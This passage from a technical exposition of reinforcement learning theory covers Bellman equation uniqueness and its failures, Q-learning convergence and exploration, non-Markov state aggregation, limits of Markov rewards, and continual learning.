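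Applying $\mathcal{B}$ repeatedly to any starting table shows that a solution exists. Each change is at most $\gamma$ times the previous one, so the tables converge to a limit, which solves the equation. If the first table was a distance $D$ from the solution, the table after $k$ rounds is within $\gamma^k D$ of it. For the can-collecting robot, starting from zeros, $D$ is 4, so the bound after three rounds is 0.5, and the actual error is 0.375. Convergence is slower when future rewards matter more. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a starting table of zeros, the bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 66 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and after 917 rounds at $\gamma = 0.99$.

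It remains to show that the solution is the value of the best policy. Let $V$ be the solution and let $\pi$ be a greedy policy, one that always picks an action attaining the maximum. Then $V$ also solves the Bellman equation for $\pi$ itself. That equation has only one solution too, by the same argument, and the true value of $\pi$ solves it. So $V$ is what $\pi$ really earns. Bounded rewards matter here, because they make the discounted sum finite for every policy. (A finite table of rewards is always bounded.)

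Any policy other than $\pi$ earns at most $V$. Following it for one step and then receiving $V$ cannot give more than $V$, because $V$ is already the value of taking the best action. The same argument, repeated, shows this for following it for $k$ steps and then receiving $V$. What comes after step $k$ contributes only $\gamma^k$ times a bounded amount, which goes to zero as $k$ grows, so the bound also holds when the policy is followed forever. It holds even if the policy uses the whole history, because in a Markov environment knowing the history cannot lead to a better action than the best one for the current state.

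The theorem applies only to the equation for the best policy. Values that solve the equation for a poor policy, like those of the robot that always waits, do not solve the equation for the best policy.

In practice an agent's values are only approximately right. Belomestny and colleagues report that if every action value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, a greedy policy loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is $4\varepsilon$ at the robot's discount of one half, but $200\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

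### Which preferences lead to a discounted return

The proof assumes that the agent should maximise a discounted sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions that someone's preferences must meet for a sum of rewards to represent them. These preferences are between probability distributions over finite histories, and the environment need not be Markov.

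Four of their axioms come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between any two distributions. Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Independence requires that a preference for A over B remain when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

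These axioms give every history $h$ a utility $u(h)$, such that the preferred distribution is the one with the higher expected utility. They don't yet give a reward for each step. We could define the reward as the change in utility at that step, but it might then depend on everything that happened before. A fifth axiom, Temporal $\gamma$-Indifference, removes this dependence. Let $\tau$ be a transition, consisting of an observation and an action, and let $\tau h$ be the history $h$ with $\tau$ placed in front of it. In terms of utilities, the axiom is

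$$u(\tau h) - u(\tau h') = \gamma(\tau)\,\big[u(h) - u(h')\big].$$

Putting the same transition in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that transition. If $h'$ is the empty history, with utility 0, and $r(\tau)$ stands for the utility of $\tau$ alone, this becomes

$$u(\tau h) = r(\tau) + \gamma(\tau)\,u(h),$$

which has the same form as the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when such a reward and discount exist, with every $\gamma(\tau)$ between 0 and 1.

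The contraction proof assumes a single discount below 1, but the axioms allow the discount to vary between transitions or to equal 1 for all of them. Preferences that satisfy the axioms can therefore lead to a Bellman equation that the proof does not cover.

Some sensible goals also violate the axioms. Suppose the robot's owner wants as many cans as possible, provided that the expected number of rescues is at most one half. Plan A brings in 5 cans with no rescue, and plan B brings in 8 cans with one certain rescue. The owner prefers A, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose each plan is replaced by a fair coin flip between that plan and an idle day. The gamble on A brings in 2.5 cans on average, and the gamble on B brings in 4 cans and half a rescue, which is within the limit. The owner now prefers the gamble on B, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar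 example to show that constrained problems fall outside the reward hypothesis as they define it.

### Without a discount

Many tasks have no natural discount. If an agent has to reach a target, the obvious value of a state is the probability of ever getting there from it. Suppose that in some state the agent can stay where it is, or try a route that reaches the target half the time and otherwise fails for good. The Bellman equation for this state is

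$$V = \max(V, \tfrac12).$$

The true value is one half, but every larger number also solves the equation. If the agent believes the value is 0.8, staying appears to be worth 0.8, so the agent can stay forever without discovering the mistake. With a discount of 0.9, staying would appear to be worth only 0.72, so 0.8 would no longer solve the equation.

Adding a discount would change the task, however. At $\gamma = 0.9$, certain arrival after ten steps counts for about 0.35, less than a 60% chance of arriving immediately. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, avoid discounting by excluding regions where the agent can remain forever without finishing. They note that a standard construction converts any finite MDP to this form by merging each such region into a single state.

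Even then, the Bellman operator does not contract if we measure the distance between two value functions by their largest gap at any state. Chang and Bansal recover a contraction by dividing the gap at each state by the expected time until the task ends. If no policy takes more than $T$ steps on average from any state, the contraction factor is at most $1 - 1/T$. For $T = 10$, the factor is at most 0.9, the same bound that a discount of 0.9 gives.

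### A control problem with two solutions

Uniqueness can also fail in a problem that looks ordinary. Let the state be a number $x$, the action a number $u$, and the next state $2x + u$. With $u = 0$, the state doubles at every step. Each step costs $x^2 + u^2$, and the agent has to minimize the total undiscounted cost. A cost is a negative reward, so the equation has a minimum instead of a maximum.

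Try a value function of the form $V(x) = Px^2$. The Bellman equation becomes

$$Px^2 = \min_u \big[x^2 + u^2 + P(2x+u)^2\big].$$

The minimum is at $u = -\frac{2P}{1+P}\,x$, which makes the next state $\frac{2}{1+P}\,x$. Substituting this back gives

$$P = 1 + \frac{4P}{1+P}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad P^2 - 4P - 1 = 0.$$

This equation has two solutions, $P = 2 \pm \sqrt5$.

| | $P = 2+\sqrt5 \approx 4.236$ | $P = 2-\sqrt5 \approx -0.236$ |
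|---|---|---|
| Action | $u = -1.618x$ | $u = 0.618x$ |
| Next state | $0.382x$ | $2.618x$ |
| States after $x = 1$ | 0.382, 0.146, 0.056, … | 2.618, 6.854, 17.944, … |
| Actual total cost from $x = 1$ | 4.236 | Infinite |

The negative solution is absurd as a prediction, since no step has a negative cost, but it still satisfies the Bellman equation at every state. From $x = 1$, the agent incurs a cost of 1.382 and moves to 2.618, where the predicted cost is $-1.618$. The total is $-0.236$, which matches the predicted cost at $x = 1$, as the equation requires. Each step has a higher cost than the last, but the predicted cost of the remaining steps always falls by enough to offset it.

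Applying the equation $k$ times shows what is missing:

$$V(x_0) = \text{cost of the first } k \text{ steps} + V(x_k).$$

$V(x_0)$ is the actual total cost only if the leftover term $V(x_k)$ goes to zero as $k$ grows. For the positive solution, $V(x_k)$ goes to zero because the state shrinks towards 0, but for the negative solution it falls without limit. In the finite, discounted setting, the leftover term is $\gamma^k V(s_k)$, which always goes to zero because the values are bounded.

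The contraction proof fails here because there is no discount and the costs have no upper bound. The uniqueness argument requires the gap between the two solutions to have a finite maximum, but the gap is $4.472x^2$, which has none. Adding a discount of 0.9 fixes only the first problem. The equation then has the solutions 4.156 and −0.267, and acting on the second still multiplies the state by 2.634 at every step. The state grows so fast that the discounted leftover term also grows, by a factor of about 6.2 per step.

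Infinitely many states alone do not cause this failure. With a discount below 1 and bounded costs, the equation has only one bounded solution even if the state varies continuously, because the contraction argument works for any number of states as long as the largest gap is finite.

### Many dimensions, and networks that find the wrong solution

The same thing happens in systems with more than one dimension. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) studies linear systems with $n$-dimensional states and quadratic costs. The number $P$ then becomes an $n \times n$ matrix, and the Bellman equation becomes the matrix Riccati equation.

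They solve it by building a matrix of size $2n \times 2n$ from the dynamics and the costs. If the actions can influence every part of the state and the costs reflect every part of it, half of this matrix's eigenvectors correspond to motion that dies out and half to motion that grows. Each choice of $n$ eigenvectors gives a candidate for $P$, and the controlled system then moves in the way those eigenvectors describe. The number of choices is

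$$\binom{2n}{n},$$

which is 2 for one dimension, 6 for two and 184,756 for ten. Only the choice of all the eigenvectors that die out makes the system stable.

You and colleagues conclude that there are at least this many solutions. This is not true in general, because their construction requires inverting a matrix that may have no inverse, so some choices of eigenvectors may give no solution. One counterexample is a continuous-time system with two dimensions that don't interact, one growing at rate 1 and the other at rate 2, and with all other matrices equal to the identity. Each dimension has two solutions, which can be combined freely, so the system has exactly four quadratic solutions rather than six. With $n$ separate dimensions of different growth rates, there are $2^n$ solutions, so the number still grows exponentially, and only one of them is stable.

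To see whether this matters for learning, they trained a neural network on a two-dimensional system in continuous time, with all the matrices equal to the identity. The stable solution is $2.414$ times the identity matrix. The other solutions are all unstable. One is $-0.414$ times the identity, and infinitely many lie between it and the stable solution. The network, which had three layers of 128 units, trained on 10,000 random states until the mean squared error in the Bellman equation was below 0.0001. It learned the $-0.414$ solution, apart from an added constant, and the resulting controller drove the system away from its target.

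The paper argues that a network is likely to find a bad solution because there are so many of them, but its results suggest that the starting point matters more than how many bad solutions there are. Two common ways of setting the initial weights tended to lead to the $-0.414$ solution, while other initial weights led elsewhere. The paper suggests that the usual small weights start the network closer to $-0.414$ than to $2.414$.

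One possible remedy is to fix some values in advance, but this can still allow a wrong solution. Suppose we require the correct value, 2.414, at every point on a circle of radius 1 around the target. The bad solution plus 2.828 meets this requirement, and it still solves the undiscounted equation, which depends only on differences between values. Requiring specific values in more places can leave the equation with no solution.

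You et al. instead propose a network that cannot represent the bad solutions. Its output is a sum of squares plus a small multiple of the squared distance from the target, and its layers have no constant terms. The predicted cost is therefore zero at the target and positive everywhere else, for any weights. If such a function solves the undiscounted equation exactly, the system is stable, because the predicted cost falls along every path by the cost the agent incurs and cannot fall below zero. In the one-dimensional example, the restriction rules out $P = -0.236$.

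They tested the network on the linear system, a cart balancing a pole, and a drone moving in two dimensions. On the cart and the drone, both their network and an ordinary one reduced the Bellman error, but the ordinary one produced unstable controllers. Their network also achieved lower costs than Lutter and colleagues' earlier method, which gradually changes the discount during training.

| Task | Cost with the restricted network | Cost with the earlier method |
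|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.87 | 4.38 |
| Cart and pole | 6.98 | 10.28 |
| Drone | 8.64 | 362.31 |

The linear experiment is the clearest evidence, because the learned function can be compared with a known wrong solution. On the other tasks, the ordinary network might have learned a different exact solution or only a poor approximation. A small average Bellman error isn't enough to tell which happened, because *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) constructs an MDP in which the largest error in the values can exceed the average Bellman error by any chosen factor.

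The remedy also requires a known resting point, so it does not suit walking, where the goal is a repeating movement. Moreover, minimising the stated cost does not always require stability. *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2017) analyses a system like the one above but with a cost of only $u^2$. If the state doubles at each step without control, the optimal policy is to apply no control, which has zero cost even though the state grows without bound. The Bellman equation has two solutions, $P = 0$, which gives this optimal cost, and $P = 3$, which gives the lowest cost of any linear policy that brings the state to rest.

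Requiring nonnegative values would not rule out either solution. Repeatedly applying the Bellman operator converges to $P = 3$ from any positive starting value but stays at $P = 0$ if it starts there. The network of You and colleagues could represent only $P = 3$, which is probably the solution an engineer would want, although it is not optimal under the cost function.

### Learning the solution from experience

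So far the dynamics have been known. Even the networks in these experiments used the equations of motion to calculate their errors. A reinforcement learner usually has only the transitions it experiences, so it may not find the correct solution even when the equation has no other.

Q-learning replaces the average over possible next states with the one state that actually followed. Each update therefore moves an entry towards what the Bellman operator would give, plus some noise that averages out to zero. The theorem in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a finite MDP with bounded rewards and a discount below 1. Its table of values converges to the optimal one with probability 1 if the agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often, and if the learning rates $\eta_1, \eta_2, \dots$ for each pair satisfy

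$$\sum_n \eta_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n \eta_n^2 < \infty.$$

The condition on the sum lets the agent correct an initial error of any size. If the rates were $1/4, 1/9, 1/16$ and so on, their sum would be finite, and an entry with a fixed, noiseless target would keep half of its initial error forever. The condition on the squares makes the noise average out. A constant rate of 0.1 violates it, so in a noisy environment the entries keep fluctuating. Rates of $1/n$ satisfy both conditions.

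Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, produced the first computer-checked proof that Q-learning converges when its experience comes from one continuous run. The work was motivated partly by serious errors in published convergence proofs in this field. Zhang's theorem assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy while it learns, and that this policy can get from any state-action pair to any other and doesn't lock the agent into a regular cycle. The policy doesn't have to be good, because Q-learning estimates the values of the best policy whichever policy supplies the experience. Zhang notes that allowing the policy to change with the learned values would require a major extension of the proof.

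A greedy learner has exactly that kind of policy, and it can fail in a very small problem. Suppose there is one state and two actions, one paying 0.5 and the other paying 1. The discount is 0.9, both estimates start at zero, and the agent breaks ties in favour of the action that pays 0.5. It tries that action first. The estimate rises above zero, so the agent chooses the same action again, and it never tries the other one. The estimate settles where

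$$Q = 0.5 + 0.9\,Q,$$

which is at 5. The learned values are $(5, 0)$, while the true values are $(9.5, 10)$.

The equation has only one solution here, and it isn't $(5, 0)$. For the untried action, the right-hand side is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, but the table contains 0. The agent never detects this discrepancy, because its temporal-difference error is zero on every transition it experiences.

Occasional random choices solve the problem. If the agent picks an action at random on 10% of its steps, a method called $\varepsilon$-greedy, it tries the better action on 5% of all steps. Starting from $(5, 0)$ with a learning rate of 0.1, the better action needs 23 tries to get the higher estimate, which takes about 460 steps on average. The values then converge to $(9.5, 10)$. The agent still chooses the worse action 5% of the time, so its average reward is 0.975 instead of 1 unless it gradually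 explores less.

Infinitely many visits are enough to learn correct values, but an agent may need fewer to behave well. If both estimates start at 20, the greedy agent tries both actions, because each returns less than its estimate and so the estimate falls. With a learning rate of 0.1, the better action's estimate approaches 10, while the other's stops just below 10 because the agent no longer chooses that action. The worse action's true value is 9.5, so its estimate stays too high, but the policy is optimal.

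More generally, *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for greedy learning to succeed in problems where the agent knows in advance which patterns of reward are possible. Success means that the average loss per step goes to zero, whereas in the example above it stays at 0.5. The condition concerns what the agent can infer from the rewards it sees. When it holds, almost any other algorithm succeeds too, so greedy learning works only where exploration hardly matters. Agents that plan with a Bayesian mixture can value an action for what it might reveal, but whether they explore enough depends on their prior.

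The tabular learner of de los Riscos and colleagues also chooses actions greedily, so it could get stuck in the same way. Their example therefore needs an explicit exploration condition.

Adding one isn't entirely straightforward, because the example also requires the policy to always choose a highest-valued action. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent would meet the condition for convergence but violate this requirement. The general version of the definition avoids the conflict by allowing policies that only tend to favour higher values, and the worked example should do the same.

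### When the data leave something out

In offline learning, where the data are fixed, the agent cannot explore at all. Suppose that in the same two-action problem, the data contain only the action that pays 0.5. Let $q$ be the estimate for the missing action. The only equation the data provide is

$$Q = 0.5 + 0.9\max(Q, q).$$

The solution is $Q = 5$ for any $q$ up to 5, and $Q = 0.5 + 0.9q$ for any larger $q$. The tables $(5, 0)$, $(9.5, 10)$ and $(18.5, 20)$ therefore all fit the data exactly. The full Bellman equation has a single solution, because the problem has one state, bounded rewards and a discount below 1. However, infinitely many tables satisfy the part of the equation that we can check against the data.

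More training on the same data would not help, because the data would be identical whether the missing action gave a reward of 1 or 0. No algorithm could tell the two cases apart without a further assumption. *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related result for value functions that take a goal as well as a state. Under its assumptions, enforcing the Bellman equation on the states the agent has visited eliminates none of the remaining candidate functions.

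A guarantee for learning from fixed data therefore needs an assumption beyond Bellman consistency and the Markov property. This assumption can be about which state-action pairs the data cover, or about how the values of the covered pairs constrain the values of the other pairs.

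## Theorems on the Markov assumption: what happens when the state leaves something out

The guarantees for the Bellman equation and for Q-learning relied on a Markov state. As Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, observes, taking the whole history as the state formally turns every environment into an MDP. The Bellman equation for the best policy then becomes

$$V^*(h) = \max_a \sum_{e} P(e \mid h, a)\,\big[r + \gamma V^*(hae)\big].$$

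Here $e$ is the next percept, $r$ is the reward it contains, and $hae$ is the history extended by the action and the percept. With bounded rewards and a discount below 1, the contraction argument still gives exactly one bounded solution.

The Markov assumption therefore can't be true or false until someone specifies the state. For example, the claim that the battery reading is a Markov state for a particular robot in a particular office could be false.

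The drawback of using the whole history is that no history ever repeats. In the can-collecting robot's equations, the values of high and low appear on both sides, so we can solve for them. In the equation above, the history on the right is always longer than the one on the left, so Hutter does not count it as a self-consistency condition. A Q-learner with one row per history would visit each row only once and adjust it using a later row that still had its starting value. After a million steps it would have a million rows with one sample each, so it could not average over samples.

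A learner therefore needs a map $\phi$ that sends many histories to the same state, ideally a Markov one. Hutter notes that the board position is enough in chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and that two successive snapshots are approximately enough in classical physics, because together they show velocity as well as position.

### A cue and a corridor

Suppose that at the start of each trial a sign points left or right with equal probability. The agent then walks into a corridor that looks the same in both cases, and at the end it turns left or right. It receives a reward of 1 if the turn matches the sign and 0 otherwise, and the trial ends. Rewards are not discounted within a trial.

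If the agent's state is only what it currently sees, its table has two entries for the corridor, one for each turn. Turning left gives a reward of 1 after a left sign and 0 after a right sign, so with random exploration its entry settles at 0.5, as does the entry for turning right. These values exactly solve the Bellman equation for an averaged process in which each turn is rewarded half the time, whatever the sign showed. The best possible result in that process is 0.5 per trial, while an agent that remembers the sign gets 1 per trial in the real environment.

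The averaged process also depends on who collected the data. Suppose the agent learns from recordings of someone who always follows the sign. Every recorded turn, left or right, received a reward of 1, so both entries become 1. The agent still has no reason to prefer either turn, and its average reward is 0.5.

| Agent's state in the corridor | Source of the data | Value of turning left | Value of turning right | Reward per trial |
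|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Random turns | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Corridor | Someone who follows the sign | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Corridor, after a left sign | Random turns | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without a Markov state, an agent that always chooses the highest-valued action can also do worse than one that chooses at random. Suppose a wrong turn leads back to the corridor for another try, with a discount of 0.9 per try. An agent that sees only the corridor and always turns left never finishes when the sign pointed right, so its value is 0.5. If it flips a coin each time, its value satisfies $V = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9\,V$, which gives about 0.91. A finite discounted MDP, by contrast, always has a deterministic optimal policy.

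The loss can be much larger than in this example. *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) cites a 1994 result by Singh and colleagues that the best policy can be arbitrarily better than the best fixed, deterministic policy that uses only the current observation.

### Convergence to the averaged process

Q-learning's behaviour in the corridor is an instance of a general theorem. Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, consider finitely many states and actions in an environment that need not be Markov. They assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. For each such pair, the long-run averages of the reward and of what follows must settle down. The learning rate must be essentially one over the number of visits to the pair. Q-learning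 then converges to the solution of

$$Q(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar P$ are those long-run averages.

An agent can therefore reach Bellman consistency without the Markov property, but its values are then not guaranteed to be right for the real environment. This matters for de los Riscos and colleagues' definition of reinforcement learning, because an agent could pass the Bellman test in the averaged process while its state fails the Markov test.

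The requirement on the learning rate is stricter than the usual one. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (Kara and Yüksel, 2021), explains why with an environment that alternates between two conditions. The same thing can happen in the corridor if the sign points left on odd trials and right on even trials. Suppose the learning rate is $1/n$ on odd trial $n$ and zero on even trials. If the agent turns at random, these rates still satisfy the two standard conditions on sums, but the agent learns only from left signs, so its values converge to 1 for left and 0 for right. In an MDP, every sample for a pair comes from the same distribution, so it matters less how the agent weights them.

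Practical agents rarely use only the current observation. Most algorithms for partially observed problems either keep a finite window of the history or compress it with a recurrent neural network, which updates a summary at each step, according to *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2023). The resulting state is generally not Markov either. The paper shows that Q-learning on such a summary converges in the tabular case, but the quality of the solution it converges to depends on what the summary retains.

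### Merging histories that have the same values

A state can omit information that affects what happens next without harming the agent, as long as that information doesn't affect the optimal values. Majeed and Hutter require any two histories with the same state to have the same optimal value for every action. Q-learning then converges to the true optimal values if rewards are bounded, the agent can always get from any state to any other, and the learning rates satisfy the standard conditions.

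Their proof adapts the contraction argument. The expected update now depends on the history, so the operator can differ at each step. But all these operators shrink errors by the factor $\gamma$ and have the same fixed point, because the optimal values are the same for every history that maps to the same state. The order in which the agent applies them therefore doesn't matter. The condition is also necessary for learning the true optimal values, because a table indexed by states cannot hold two values for the same state and action.

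Hutter gives an example with four observations and no choice of action, which is easy to check at $\gamma = \tfrac12$:

| Observation | Reward | Next observation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/6 | 01 or 10, equally likely | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 01 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 5/6 | 00 or 11, equally likely | 4/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 00 | 4/3 |

Suppose the agent sees only the second digit. From 00 the next digit is 0 half the time, while from 10 it is never 0, so the digit is not a Markov state. But the rewards exactly offset this difference, so the digit still determines the value. Q-learning converged to the right values when Majeed and Hutter ran it on a version with $\gamma = 0.9$.

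They also tested an environment where the chance of success depends on the agent's entire record of successes. Q-learning, with three states and two actions, again converged. In both examples, the rewards have to exactly offset the differences in what happens next, which would rarely happen outside a designed problem.

An approximate version is therefore more useful. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the optimal action values of histories in the same state differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Hutter considers the MDP obtained by averaging over the histories in each state, with any weights. He proves that its optimal values are within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones, and that its best policy loses at most

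$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in the original environment. The bound is $8\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.5$, but $20{,}000\,\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. No policy can lose more than 100 at that discount, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.005.

Majeed and Hutter left approximate merging as an open problem for Q-learning. Kara and Yüksel's later theorem seems to fill much of this gap, because the averaged process to which Q-learning converges is an MDP of the kind Hutter's bound covers. In the corridor, the bound guarantees nothing, because the value of turning left is 1 after one sign and 0 after the other, so $\varepsilon$ is 1.

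An agent can choose the wrong action even when all the histories merged into a state have the same best action. In another of Hutter's examples, action $x$ pays 1/6 in one situation and 1 in another, and always leads to the first. Action $y$ pays 0 and 1/2 respectively, and leads to either situation with equal probability. For an agent that cares only about the next reward, $x$ is better in both. If the agent merges the two situations and judges each action by its average reward over a long run of that action, it finds that $x$ averages 1/6, because $x$ always leads to the first situation, and $y$ averages 1/4. It therefore chooses $y$, even though the merged state can represent the correct policy of always choosing $x$.

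### How much memory is enough

Kara and Yüksel's 2021 paper gives a bound for agents that remember a fixed number of steps in partially observed MDPs (POMDPs), where a hidden state is Markov but the agent sees only an observation related to it. The agent's state is its latest observation and the previous $N$ observations and actions.

If the hidden state settles into a single long-run distribution under exploration, and the agent tries every action with every window infinitely often, Q-learning converges to the optimal values of an approximate model. In this model, the hidden state $N$ steps ago has the long-run distribution, whatever happened before, and the window is used to update that distribution. The starting distribution hardly matters if the window is informative enough or if the influence of past states fades quickly enough.

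The size of the loss depends on two overlaps. Let $\delta_T$ be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two hidden states under the same action, and let $\delta_O$ be the smallest overlap between the observation probabilities of any two hidden states. If $\lambda = (1-\delta_T)(2-\delta_O)$ is below 1, and exploration reaches every hidden state, the expected loss is at most

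$$\frac{4\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\lambda^N,$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step.

One of their test problems is a machine that is either working or broken, with a sensor that is right 70% of the time. If the agent does nothing, a broken machine stays broken at the next step with probability 0.9, and a working one breaks with probability 0.4. The two distributions share 0.4 on "broken" and 0.1 on "working", so the overlap is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the agent makes a repair. The sensor's overlap is 0.6, so $\lambda = 0.5 \times 1.4 = 0.7$.

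A repair costs 3 and a step with a broken machine costs 1, so $c_{\max}$ is 4. At a discount of 0.8, the bound is $400 \times 0.7^N$. No policy can lose more than 20, so the bound is informative only from $N = 9$, where there are already 524,288 possible windows. Kara and Yüksel warn that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the window. But the bound is pessimistic. In their simulations, windows covering only one or two past steps reduced the loss, even in versions where $\lambda$ was above 1.

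Now suppose the corridor is long, so the agent must take ten steps between the sign and the turn, and can only walk forward until then. A window that covers the previous nine steps is no better than no memory, but a window that covers ten solves the task. The two signs lead to hidden states with no overlap, so $\lambda$ is 2 and the bound gives no guarantee for any window length.

### Testing a state against data

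Low Bellman error does not show that a state is Markov. Hutter notes that the averaged MDP satisfies its own Bellman equation exactly even if the map sends every history to a single state. A useful test of the Markov property therefore has to use information that the state leaves out.

In the corridor this is easy if the agent turns at random and keeps a log. In the trials where it turned left, the reward was always 1 after a left sign and 0 after a right sign. The sign helps predict the reward, so the corridor alone is not a Markov state. Hutter mentions that Andrew McCallum's 1996 U-tree algorithm uses Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. These check whether two samples are likely to come from the same distribution, and U-tree uses them to decide whether to split a state.

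Such a test can reject the Markov property but can't establish it. A state that passes a comparison on the last five observations may still omit relevant information from the sixth most recent. Testing one feature at a time can also miss a dependence on a combination of features. For example, if the correct turn depends on whether two signs agree, neither sign alone improves the prediction.

The problem may also be undetectable in the data. In recordings of someone who always follows the sign, every turn has a reward of 1, so knowing the sign doesn't improve the prediction. The corridor then passes every test of the Markov property, however many trials are recorded.

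Since the agent needs correct values more than a Markov state, Hutter suggests comparing state maps by their values. If splitting a state leaves the estimated values and best actions unchanged, the agent can keep the smaller map. Splitting the corridor by the sign changes the values from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 0, so the split is worthwhile. Hutter acknowledges that the condition on the true optimal values can't be checked in practice. The comparison covers only the maps the agent considers.

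### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

An MDP also requires the reward to depend only on the current state and action, which restricts the goals we can give an agent. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, it gives an example of an environment and a task that no Markov reward function captures.

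Suppose a robot passes people in two hallways. Its owner doesn't mind whether it keeps left or right, as long as it does the same in both. The acceptable policies are left–left and right–right. If a reward makes both policies optimal, they have the same optimal values, so in each hallway both left and right must attain the maximum in the Bellman equation. But then keeping left in one hallway and right in the other is also optimal, which the owner doesn't accept.

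The problem is solved if the robot's state also records which side it used last time, because the reward can then depend on whether it kept to the same side. For a fixed definition of the state, the paper provides algorithms that efficiently find a suitable reward function or determine that none exists.

A larger state does not help with every goal. The owner in the earlier example, who limits the expected number of rescues, violates the independence axiom, so no reward can represent those preferences, even if it depends on the whole history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markovian reward to express three classes of task: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One modal task is to always remain able to return to the starting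 point.

### Replacing the MDP in continual learning

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the MDP should not be the standard description of the problem because it is a poor fit for agents that should never stop learning. They also criticise three related habits: aiming to produce a finished policy or value function, evaluating it by expected return, and testing on tasks that restart. Each habit makes the others seem natural. A finished policy, for example, makes sense only if there is a fixed best policy to find.

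They mainly argue that if a fixed policy is optimal, the agent can stop learning once it has found that policy. They also point out that real environments do not restart, so an agent cannot repeat its life to estimate an expected return. Moving to POMDPs would not resolve their objection, which is mainly to assumptions that usually accompany both MDPs and POMDPs, such as the ability to revisit every state.

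They replace the MDP with a history process, which gives the probability of the next observation for any history and action and assumes nothing else about the environment. The agent has its own state, a set of policies over that state, and a learning rule $\sigma$ that selects a policy after each history. They evaluate the agent by comparing it with a systematic change $d$ to the policies it selects:

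$$\rho_T(d) = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid d(\sigma), h_t\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid \sigma, h_t\big] \Big).$$

$G_t$ is the discounted reward over a fixed number of steps after history $h_t$. The agent is hindsight rational if its regret goes to zero for every change in a chosen set, such as the set of changes that always substitute one fixed policy.

Suppose an agent that remembers the sign learns to follow it and then stops learning. After 1,000 trials, the rule permanently reverses. By trial 100,000 the agent has earned 1,000, while always going against the sign would have earned 99,000. If we count only the reward of the current trial, the agent's regret averages 0.98 per trial. An agent that continued to learn could bring its average regret close to zero.

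The measure has weaknesses, some of which Bowling and Elelimy discuss. They accept that it can't in general rank two agents, because the comparison starts from histories that the agent itself reached. A robot that ruins its battery on the first day can therefore have almost no regret later, because by then no policy would help. The measure also can't be used to detect a cue missing from the state. An agent that sees only the corridor has no regret compared with other policies over the same state, since they all earn 0.5.

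Some practical evidence supports continued learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed agents should keep learning if they still receive a reward signal and cannot represent or find an optimal policy. They cite the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system that matches drivers with riders and updates its value estimates as it operates. The system brought in more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. But it still uses the ideas of standard reinforcement learning, so its success is better evidence for continual learning than for abandoning the MDP. Behdin and colleagues also concede that a fixed policy is enough when the environment is within the agent's capacity, as with a program that has solved checkers.

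The best defence of the MDP is another theorem in Hutter's paper. Group histories by their optimal action values, rounded to a fine grid. For any environment, however complicated or changeable, the averaged MDP over these groups has a policy that loses at most $\varepsilon'$ in the original environment. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of states is at most

$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

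With two actions, $\gamma = 0.5$ and a permitted loss of 0.1, this is 57,600 states for any environment. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) builds on this idea. Majeed accepts that the real world is neither stationary nor Markov, but argues that agents with suitable abstractions can still act optimally in a very wide range of environments.

On this view, a changing world can still have a fixed optimal policy, because the state can record the changes. In the corridor with a reversal, the state could include whether following the sign would have led to reward in the previous trial. The fixed policy is then to follow the sign if it would have, and to go against it otherwise. This policy loses only one trial when the rule reverses, and an observer would say that the agent had learned the new rule.

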